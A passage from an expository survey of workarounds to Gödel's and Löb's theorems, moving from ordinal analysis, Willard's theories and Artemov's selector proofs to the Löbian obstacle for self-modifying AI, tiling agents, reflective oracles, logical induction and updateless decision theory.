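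Logicians have since calculated the ordinals of many other theories, a subject called ordinal analysis. For instance, *The Veblen functions for computability theorists* (2009) gives the much larger ordinal Γ₀ for ATR₀, a theory much stronger than PA. Few workarounds have produced so much, and even someone with no interest in whether arithmetic is consistent can use the results to show that a given theory can't prove a theorem.

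### Justifying part of mathematics

Another response is to keep Hilbert's finitary standard but apply it to only part of mathematics. Simpson (1988) asked how much infinite mathematics one can develop in theories that prove no new finitary statements. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, he answers "quite a large part".

His main example is WKL₀, which adds weak König's lemma to some basic axioms. The lemma states that every infinite tree whose branches are sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. Hilbert's critics disliked this kind of assumption, because some computable trees of this sort have infinite paths but no computable one. Harvey Friedman proved a conservation result for sentences of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that *R*(*x*, *y*)", where *R* is a relation that PRA can check by calculation. If WKL₀ proves such a sentence, PRA proves it too, though the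 proof that uses infinite trees may be shorter or easier to find.

The conservation result implies that WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is. The equation 0 = 1 is a trivial case of the sentences the result covers, so if WKL₀ proved it, PRA would too. Hilbert would also have wanted a finitary proof of the conservation result itself, and proof theorists have supplied one.

WKL₀ can prove that many differential equations have solutions, and that whenever open intervals cover the line from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already do. Over weaker axioms, these theorems also imply weak König's lemma, so proving them requires the full strength of the lemma. WKL₀ cannot prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence and requires axioms far stronger than PRA.

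Here the doubt did shrink. Someone who trusts PRA can use all of WKL₀ to prove statements of Friedman's form without trusting anything more. The remaining doubt is about PRA, which cannot prove its own consistency, but Hilbert never thought that finitary reasoning needed justification. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because WKL₀ does not contain all of PA. Simpson's post *Hilbert's program and RCF* quotes Friedman on a related success, PRA's proof that elementary algebra and geometry are consistent. That theory deals with real numbers and cannot define the whole numbers, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

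### Theories that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. An operation is total if it gives a result for all inputs. PA proves that adding 1, addition and multiplication are total. A theory can prove facts such as 3 × 4 = 12 without proving that every pair of numbers has a product. Willard found that some theories of this kind can prove their own consistency.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency simply by assuming it. One of their axioms states that no contradiction follows from the axioms, including this one. We could add such an axiom to PA, but the new theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The hard part of Willard's work was to show that weaker theories can contain the axiom and remain consistent.

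How weak the theory has to be depends on which proofs the axiom covers. Ordinary formal proofs use the rule that *x* and *x* → *y* give *y*, which lets one prove a lemma and use it later. Tableau proofs lack this rule and instead break a statement into smaller and smaller parts. In PA the difference hardly matters, because PA can show that every ordinary proof has a tableau version. But the tableau version may be enormously longer, and a weak theory cannot prove that there is a number large enough to encode it.

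Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sets out how much arithmetic a theory can prove while also proving its own consistency. Some theories that prove addition total, but not multiplication, can prove that no tableau proof from their axioms ends in a contradiction. The theories that can prove this for ordinary proofs do not even prove that every number has a successor. Results by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris show that natural theories that prove every number has a successor cannot also prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. Willard, building on Adamowicz and Zbierski, showed that natural theories that prove multiplication total cannot prove their own consistency even for tableau proofs.

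Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, *n* doublings give a number with about *n* binary digits, while *n* squarings give one with about 2^*n* digits. Gödel's argument requires numbers large enough to encode proofs about proofs, and addition produces them too slowly.

This work did little to reduce the doubt. Adding an axiom that a theory is consistent gives no evidence that it is. The evidence comes from Willard's own proofs, which use stronger mathematics from outside the theory. The theories are also too weak for most ordinary purposes. But Willard and the others did show fairly precisely how much arithmetic Gödel's theorem needs. A theory can describe its own proofs without being subject to the theorem, which one might not have guessed before this work.

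### Checking proofs one at a time

Sergei Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) leaves PA unchanged but redefines what it means to prove PA consistent. It treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each number *n*, that *n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves each statement by a finite check, but that alone is a weak consistency proof. Artemov therefore asks for a "selector proof", which combines a computable procedure, the selector, that turns any *n* into a PA proof of the *n*th statement with a single PA proof that the procedure always works.

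He obtains one by using partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. Given a proof *D* in PA, the selector finds a level high enough for every line of *D*. It then constructs a PA proof that the axioms in *D* are true at that level, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false, so *D* does not end in 0 = 1. In symbols, PA proves that for every *n*, □(*n* is not a proof of 0 = 1). Con(PA) is the same sentence without the □, and PA still does not prove it.

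Artemov's case for counting this as a consistency proof is partly historical, because Hilbert's method of replacing terms also took one proof at a time. He adds that mathematicians routinely prove general facts this way. Induction in PA is a series of axioms, one for each formula, and nobody concludes that PA lacks induction. He also argues that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency requires. The axioms of PA cannot exclude "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Some structures that satisfy all the axioms contain a non-standard number that meets the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although no finite proof corresponds to it. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) concludes that Gödel's theorem is correct but that people were wrong to infer from it that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. The survey *Current research on Gödel's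 incompleteness theorems* (2020) agrees that his work vindicates Hilbert's programme "to some extent".

The main reply to Artemov is that he has changed the statement. If we read PA as a theory about the ordinary whole numbers, as people normally do, then Con(PA) means precisely that no proof of a contradiction exists. Artemov's selector proof establishes that PA proves each case. We can conclude that all the cases are true only if we trust what PA proves, which is what was in question. For any particular *n*, we can take this step within PA, but we could also have checked that *n* directly in PA.

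Heck (2019) sharpened the objection in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. A weak fragment of PA proves the corresponding claim about every theory that contains some basic arithmetic, even about PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If a number *n* is not a proof of 0 = 1, the theory can prove this by calculation. If *n* is such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that *n* is not a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov (2019) answered that this was not his proposal. In the 2024 paper he accepts that a selector built on Heck's trick satisfies the formal definition, but he calls its output in the bad case a "fake proof" and requires the selector to come from a genuine argument that *D* contains no contradiction.

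This means that someone has to judge informally which selectors are genuine. In his 2026 paper Artemov replies that Gödel's side also needs informal judgement, to rule out contrived formulas for consistency that PA does prove. That is a fair point about the definitions, but it does not help with the doubt. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) uses a result that goes back to Ignjatović to show that a theory *T* has a selector proof that a theory *W* is consistent if and only if *T* proves that Con(*T*) implies Con(*W*). Any theory meets this condition when *W* is *T* itself. For PA, the condition is only that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". PA has no selector proof that PA plus the axiom Con(PA) is consistent. Gadsby notes that the selectors this theorem supplies are not always genuine in Artemov's sense, and does not take sides on what consistency means.

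So about as much doubt remains as before, but it now concerns the step from "PA proves it" to "it is true". Artemov also thinks his result removes a logical barrier to self-verifying AI. A machine that reasons in PA could attach a certificate to each of its proofs, but the certificate would be another PA proof and would reassure only people who already trusted PA.

Selector proofs have other uses. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used them to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is. Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of Goodstein's theorem, and that the statements with selector proofs in PA are exactly those for which PA can verify a certain kind of infinite proof of height at most ε₀. For ordinary theorems of PA the height has to be below ε₀, so selector proofs take PA exactly one step further on Gentzen's scale.

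## Löb's theorem: agents that must prove their successors safe

Anyone who trusts a theory *T* accepts □*x* → *x*, the statement that if *T* proves *x*, then *x* is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove this statement only if it also proves *x*. His theorem applies to the same theories as Gödel's second theorem, which is the special case where *x* is 0 = 1. For instance, PA proves "if PA proves that seven is prime, then seven is prime" only because it proves that seven is prime. It does not prove "if PA proves that eight is prime, then eight is prime", however obvious that seems, because it would then have to prove that eight is prime.

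*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses the three facts about □ from Gödel's proof and a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *x*. So *L* amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *x*".

1. Reasoning inside *T*, suppose □*L*. Then *T* proves □*L* → *x*, because that is equivalent to *L*. It also proves □*L*, by the third fact. Together these give a proof of *x*. So *T* proves that □*L* implies □*x*.
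2. We are assuming that *T* proves □*x* → *x*. So *T* proves that □*L* implies *x*.
3. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
4. By the first fact, *T* then proves □*L*, and by step 2 it proves *x*.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. Such a sentence *H* is equivalent to □*H*, so *T* proves □*H* → *H* and, by Löb's theorem, also proves *H*.

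### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked what Löb's theorem means for an AI that rewrites itself. They did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. They wanted agents that tile, meaning that each agent approves successors with the same decision rule and goals as its own, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

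Yudkowsky uses proofs because small risks add up. If each of a million modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, the total chance is about 63%. Proofs from true axioms, however many there are, avoid the risk that testing on examples leaves each time.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*, perhaps on a faster computer. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, and knows only that the successor will take an action *b* only if □(*b* is safe). To approve the successor, it must infer from this that *b* is safe, for any *b* the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) only for actions that it already proves safe. If *T* proved this implication for every action, it would also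 prove that disastrous actions are safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It is awkward because the agent can't use the reasoning that made its rule attractive. We think an agent that acts only on safety proofs is safe because we think what *T* proves is true.

The agent can approve a successor if its own theory is stronger than the successor's. For example, an agent can approve successors that use *T* if its own theory is *T* plus every statement of the form □*x* → *x*, where □ still means "*T* proves". But this larger theory doesn't prove its own soundness (that everything it proves is true), so each generation has to use a weaker theory than the last. A designer who wants a hundred generations can start with a theory extended a hundred times in this way, but each generation uses up one extension, so an AI that was supposed to improve itself would be able to prove less each time.

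### Endless sequences and the procrastination paradox

The levels never run out if the sequence of theories goes down forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave such a sequence, *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, in which each theory proves the next one sound and none is weaker than PA. Roughly, *Tₙ* is PA plus axioms saying that if no number up to *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever *Tₙ*₊₁ proves is true. If set theory is consistent, PA can prove this condition for any particular *n*, so *Tₙ* proves *Tₙ*₊₁ sound.

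Such theories are not obviously consistent. If set theory contained a contradiction with code *k*, the extra axioms of *Tₖ* would have no effect, and *Tₖ* would be as sound as PA. The theory before it would only add the true statement that *Tₖ* is sound, and so on back to *T*₀. So if set theory is inconsistent, *T*₀ is consistent, and set theory can prove this implication. If *T*₀ were inconsistent, set theory could prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The workaround thus uses the incompleteness theorem to show that its theories are consistent.

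Consistency alone does not make them trustworthy, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows. Some agent has to press a button, but any day will do. There is a new agent every day, and each one leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It takes tomorrow's agent's proofs to be reliable, so it concludes that someone will press the button after today and leaves it alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

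The argument assumes only that each day's theory proves the next day's theory sound, so it applies to *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. It shows that each theory proves a falsehood, that somebody will press the button. Each also proves, for any particular day, that nobody presses it on that day. This is not a formal contradiction, because the axioms allow non-standard days that come after all the ordinary ones, like the non-standard numbers in Artemov's argument about PA. The theories also prove that set theory is inconsistent, since the sequence would then end.

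The paradox goes away if there is a deadline, or if the first agent fixes the number of successors in advance, because the last agent cannot leave the button to a successor. But the endless sequence was supposed to avoid a fixed number of generations. The paradox is still the most useful result of this workaround, even though the agents should obviously just press the button, because it proves that the original goal of full trust was partly a mistake. No computable sequence of true theories can give every agent full trust in the next one, and an agent with that much trust would put some tasks off forever.

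### A counter with no fixed value

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction is parametric polymorphism, an idea from the MIRI mathematician Benja Fallenstein. It adds to the theory a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies. It also adds a restricted form of self-trust, under which any statement the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1, provided κ is not zero.

Suppose the agent acts only when it has a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. It considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule, which will take over after one step. The successor will have a proof that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, from which the agent can conclude that nothing goes wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. Adding the agent's own step gives the κ steps that the rule requires. The agent can therefore approve a successor whose theory is as strong as its own.

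Everything this theory proves is true, whatever the value of κ. If κ is 0, the self-trust axioms have no effect, and the theory proves nothing false. If κ is 1, the axioms rely only on what holds for 0, so everything the theory proves is still true, and the same argument extends to 2 and every later number. An outsider can therefore learn more from the agent's proof than the agent can. If the agent proves that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, the outsider can conclude that this holds for every κ, and so that nothing ever goes wrong.

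A reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the chain of agents does not end when the counter runs out, because the agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another agent like itself. The post tried to extend the counter to infinite ordinals, but its author later found an error.

This approach works only for goals that still hold when κ gets smaller. "Nothing goes wrong for κ steps" is such a goal. "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not, because κ might be 0, and then the parent has no reason to believe the successor's proof. The agent therefore has to press the button itself. This is a fairly good outcome, since the agent can still trust its successor where that is harmless, but not where it would lead to procrastination. However, someone has to rewrite each goal to include a counter.

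Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, separates the problem of building a successor from several easier ones. Suppose a machine may act once it has proved *A*, and it builds an assistant to look for the proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine knows □*A* but not *A*, so it has to check the whole proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out. Changing the rule so that □*A* also permits the action fixes this.

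The new rule is still too narrow. The machine might prove "*A* or □*A*", which ought to permit the action, without proving either *A* or □*A*. It might also prove "for every *n*, □*A*(*n*)" without being able to prove "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)". No theory of the relevant kind can always infer the second statement from the first. Such a theory can prove "for every *n*, □(*n* is not a proof of 0 = 1)", as with Artemov's selector proofs, so the inference would let it prove its own consistency.

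Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that one is perfectly justified in asserting. If *x* holds then *x* is assertible, but the theory has no general rule for inferring *x* from "*x* is assertible". If every *A*(*n*) is assertible, so is the statement that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*. A theory with these rules can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the machine take an action whenever the statement that permits it is assertible, which deals with all the puzzles about assistants.

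The value of this depends on the starting axioms. Weaver proves that if the axioms are true, the theory never proves a false arithmetical statement, or proves that one is assertible. But if the axioms are PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent's self-trust therefore depends on an assumption about its axioms that somebody else has to make. That seems acceptable, since everyone who uses a theory has to make a similar assumption.

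A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the parent has to approve all of its future judgements at once. One option is to forbid the successor to act and use it only as an assistant. To allow a successor that acts, Weaver gives each agent a number (κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on), with axioms stating that each number is one larger than the next. Agent *i* acts if it can prove the statement that the goal will be achieved, prefixed by κᵢ repetitions of "it is assertible that". Approving a successor adds one repetition, and the parent's number is larger by one to allow for it.

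No sequence of ordinary whole numbers goes down forever, so the axioms about the κs cannot all be true of ordinary numbers. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Weaver admits that this is a non-standard solution and thinks a standard one is unlikely unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

### Payor's chocolate example

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes what the agent has to prove. In its example, someone asks a program either "would you like some chocolate?" or "here is the source code of another program, do you accept it as your successor?" We want the program to accept chocolate, and also to accept many different successors as long as no chain of successors leads to one that refuses chocolate.

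A program *X* is good if every finite chain of programs that starts with *X*, each accepting the next, contains only programs that accept chocolate. In other words, *X* accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design, which we'll call the original bot, accepts chocolate and accepts *Y* if it finds a proof that *Y* is good. If the theory is sound, the original bot is good.

But it doesn't accept itself. To do so, it would have to prove that □good(*Y*) → good(*Y*) for every *Y*. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that a *Y* that refuses chocolate is good, which is false.

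Payor replaces "good" with a new property, good′. A program *X* is good′ if it accepts chocolate and accepts a successor *Y* only if □good′(*Y*) holds. The definition refers to itself, but only inside □, so one can construct it the same way as Gödel's sentence. The new bot accepts chocolate and accepts *Y* if it finds a proof of good′(*Y*).

When the new bot considers another bot, it must prove that whatever the other bot accepts will have a proof of good′. The table shows what this requires for three candidates, all of which accept chocolate.

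| Candidate | Accepts *Y* when | What the new bot has to prove for every *Y* | Does the new bot accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new bot itself | □good′(*Y*) | □good′(*Y*) → □good′(*Y*) | Yes |
| The original bot | □good(*Y*) | □good(*Y*) → □good′(*Y*) | Yes |
| A bot that looks for a proof that a proof exists | □□good′(*Y*) | □□good′(*Y*) → □good′(*Y*) | No |

The first of these statements is trivial. Payor sketches a proof of the second using Löb's theorem. The second statement also implies that the new bot accepts every successor that the original bot would have accepted. The last statement fails for a *Y* that refuses chocolate again. *T* can refute good′(*Y*), so a proof of good′(*Y*) would yield a proof of 0 = 1. If the last statement held, *T* would therefore prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem it would prove its own inconsistency.

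The rejected bot is safe if *T* is sound, so the new bot still lacks general trust in *T*. It can't prove that its successor will accept chocolate, only that there will be a proof that the successor accepts it. For the successor's successor, it needs a proof about a proof. An outsider who trusts *T* can go from "*T* proves it" to "it is true" and conclude that every program in the chain accepts chocolate. Artemov's selector proofs leave the same step to the reader.

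Whether the method works also depends on the kind of goal. For the button, suppose we call an agent satisfactory if it presses the button or hands over to an agent that is provably satisfactory. An agent that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself is then satisfactory if and only if it is provably satisfactory. The statement that it is satisfactory is therefore Henkin's sentence, so *T* proves it, and the agent counts as satisfactory even though the button is never pressed. Payor's method works for chocolate because a program that breaks the requirement does so at a definite point in the chain.

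Payor asks whether the change is a hack. An agent could tile trivially by recognising its own source code and accepting exact copies, and good′ might be a disguised version of this. His evidence against this is that the new bot accepts the original bot, which has a different rule. A commenter objected that many properties might fit the definition of good′, so that agents using different ones would not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such properties are provably equivalent.

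Payor still calls the result brittle. It works because there happened to be room for another □ just before a search for proofs, and he would prefer a theory of self-trust from which such adjustments followed automatically. His tentative explanation is that Löb's theorem blocks a single proof, of fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are reliable, but doesn't block a promise that each new successor will come with its own proof. He doesn't claim to have a precise version of this idea. He also points out that a forum user called Giles had proposed the same solution 13 years earlier.

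The idea attracted little attention for 13 years, which counts somewhat against it. But it is the simplest of the logical workarounds, and the bot it rejects is a clear test case for the next attempt.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky never thought that a real AI would work like the agents in these papers. He compared the research to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give it is confused about chess. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a critic asked why this model was more relevant to safe AI than many others one could invent, such as treating a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky answered that the point was to start somewhere, and that a list of five properties his agents lacked would itself be progress. The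 critic replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, in which case work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, made a more specific criticism in a 2013 online discussion. He argued that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why an AI should be different. He added that researchers routinely prove facts about programs even though doing so is undecidable in general. In his view, MIRI had not thought concretely enough about the problem.

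Paul Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the significance of his work. But he thought the comparison with people left the problem open. People seem to have some justified confidence that they make good decisions because their beliefs are accurate. Nobody had a formal account of how that could work, which was a reason to look for one.

Fallenstein replied to the point about undecidability that the obstacle concerns one particular successor, which the agent has chosen and which we can see is safe. The agent fails to approve this successor because it would have to affirm that its own theory is sound. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but that is not the source of the obstacle.

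Steinhardt then suggested that the AI should make only changes that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and check all possible moves between them, or it could require a proof of safety for every change. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started by requiring a proof. The first AI in a long series can't examine the design of the millionth in detail, because a much more capable AI will have designed it. The first AI has to argue instead that the millionth is safe because each AI builds only safe successors, and this argument runs into Löb's theorem.

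By the end they had identified most of their disagreement. Fallenstein thought that ordinary human reasoning was not reliable enough for making billions of changes to one's own mind, and that something close to formal proof was needed. Steinhardt thought that human reasoning was evidence that another method existed which was safe enough and avoided the theorem.

Fallenstein was right about the logic. Steinhardt's point about undecidability addressed a different theorem, and his proposal to require proofs leads back to the obstacle. But Steinhardt also asked for a concrete example, and Fallenstein could offer only toy models and an informal picture of how a self-improving AI might work. The most capable AI systems built since then do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, which makes the toy models look less relevant than they did in 2013. However, Amin's *A Rational Defense of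 Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs which modify themselves while running be required to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth reconsidering.

The obstacle also arises outside research on self-modifying AI. The standard logics of knowledge used in game theory and computer science include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, and the usual rules hold, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including false ones. The usual logic of belief becomes inconsistent in a similar way. Excluding self-referential sentences avoids this, but people understand such sentences without difficulty. Ahrenbach offers two logics that avoid the problem and cites the work on tiling as a reason to take it seriously,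 though the logician Raymond Smullyan had already noticed the parallel between provability and belief.

Morgan Rogers went further than Steinhardt and argued in the post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that there is no obstacle. Rogers argues that any agent that uses a logic must already believe the logic is sound, or it would have no reason to act on its own proofs. This belief is about how the logic relates to the world, so it isn't a statement in the logic and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that believes its own proofs for this reason can also believe anyone else's proofs in the same logic.

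Abram Demski, who has worked on self-trust for many years, replied that adding this belief to the logic just produces a larger logic. The larger logic supports trust in agents that use the smaller one, but not in agents that share the extra belief, so the agent still can't trust itself. He also asked how Rogers's agent would behave differently from the one in the original paper. Rogers answered that it would reason the same way, and that the only difference was that it no longer had to prove its own soundness.

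Some of this was a disagreement about the word "trust". Rogers meant accepting another agent's proofs, and considered it a separate problem whether that agent would act on them properly. Demski meant handing over an important task. He argued that if the successor may act only on proofs in the smaller logic, then either it is weaker than its parent, or the parent has the same restriction and can't approve it. Years later he conceded that he had been too stubborn about the definition.

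Rogers's proposal justifies using another agent to find proofs, as Weaver's assistant does, but it gives an agent no way to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. To address that problem, Demski has turned to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, including in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025).

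## After Löb's theorem: probabilistic self-trust and cooperating programs

People usually trust things without proof, so the obvious response to Löb's theorem is to replace proof with probability. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents trust their successors. Other researchers kept proof but changed the task to one in which two programs must decide whether to cooperate, where Löb's theorem helps them.

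### A theory that assigns probabilities to its own statements

Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. If it could, one could write a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) mentions two standard responses: define truth only in a richer language, or let some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász tried a third. They added a symbol P for the probability that the theory assigns to each sentence. These probabilities must be coherent, so theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(*x*) is the sum of P(*x* and *y*) and P(*x* and not *y*).

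Ideally, P(*x*) would lie between *a* and *b* exactly when P was certain that it did. But let *G* be the sentence "P(*G*) is less than 1". If P(*G*) is less than 1, P has to be certain of that, and so certain of *G*, which makes P(*G*) equal to 1. If P(*G*) is 1, then P is certain that P(*G*) is less than 1, and by the other half of the requirement this has to be true. The 2013 scheme therefore keeps only one direction, for all fractions *a* and *b*:

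If *a* < P(*x*) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(*x*) < *b*") = 1.

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The scheme's probability function, P, assigns this statement a probability of exactly 30%. P assigns 100% probability to that value lying between 29.99% and 30.01%, but only 30% to its being below 30%. P can represent its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

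*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such a P exists. For each candidate P, take all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement correctly placing one of P's values in an interval. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some P belongs to its own collection. The proof doesn't give a way to find this P, and for PA no program could compute it. If one could, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic, adding to PA either the sentence or its negation, whichever still had a reasonable probability. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

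The obstacle also returns here. P obeys the scheme, but a contradiction follows if P assigns probability 1 to the general statement that it does. Researchers hoped that P could at least assign this statement positive probability and build more self-trust from there. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that this fails for one natural version of the statement. The theory handles each case correctly but not the general statement, as with Artemov's selector proofs.

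The scheme also doesn't specify how an agent should act. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter described a choice between a sure payoff of 5 and an option that pays 10 with probability 90%. An agent can satisfy the scheme and still always take the 5, because the scheme barely constrains the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

### Programs that predict each other

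*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applied the idea to programs instead of sentences. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The paper's oracle takes a program and a number *p*, and reports whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

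The oracle's random answers avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will return 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking this oracle a single question, even when the environment contains other agents who do the same. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other with certainty, no outcome would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, each shows heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove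 that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Game theorists usually have to list the players separately from the rest of the world, but here the players are programs within it.

But this assumes far too much to be a good answer to the problem of self-trust. An agent with a reflective oracle can predict what any program, including itself, will do. The tiling problem was about trusting successors too capable to predict, and Demski has objected that anyone can trust an agent if they can foresee everything it will do.

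Reflective oracles have been more useful in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others really do. Finding a large class of strategies for which this works is hard, because the class must also contain the best responses to beliefs about the class, and theorists proved several impossibility results. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such a class, which contains every computable strategy. The best responses are only limit-computable, which means that a program's approximations converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. The players also have to share one oracle, and it isn't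 obvious why independent players would.

This structural gain has little to do with Löb's theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws on the same work for learning agents that model one another.

### Logical induction

Real agents have no oracle and are often unsure what the result of a calculation will be. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

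Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a computable way to assign probabilities to logical sentences before finishing the calculations that would show whether they are true. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and each day's share price as the reasoner's probability. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices from which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. To construct one, they set each day's prices so that a combined trader, which adds more strategies over time, has no trade worth making.

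Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. They designed the algorithm to meet two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. For instance, if nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7. The ten additional properties are good evidence that the definition is not a trick for avoiding one theorem.

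Another property on the list is that the reasoner approaches certainty about "for every *n*, *A*(*n*)" as it checks more cases. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors lack this property. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, an inductor based on PA becomes almost sure by day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But its probability for "PA is consistent" never approaches 1, because it never rules out the non-standard numbers.

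The inductor's self-trust concerns its later probabilities. Roughly, if it supposes that it will give *x* a probability above *p* on some later day, its present probability for *x* is at least about *p*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the supposition can reveal the later probability only with limited precision. Exact precision would lead to a contradiction when *x* is the sentence "on that day, my probability for this sentence will be below one half". Supposing that the probability will be above one half makes *x* certainly false, so the inductor should now give it probability 0, but self-trust requires at least about one half. Blurring the threshold avoids the contradiction, much as the 2013 scheme avoids one by never giving an exact value.

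This is a computable form of self-trust, which the 2013 scheme could not provide. It is still far from solving the tiling problem. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm is also much too slow to use, and it forms beliefs without choosing actions.

### Agents with no reason to modify themselves

Demski and colleagues consider the actions of agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, you can only lose by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expected to refuse would want to modify itself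 to pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't have this reason to modify itself.

In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation *o* with the action *a* that maximises

E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*),

where *u* is its utility, π is its policy, and E is an average taken over its initial beliefs. A self-modifying action changes how the agent responds to other observations. The 2025 paper proves three theorems, each showing that under certain assumptions an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

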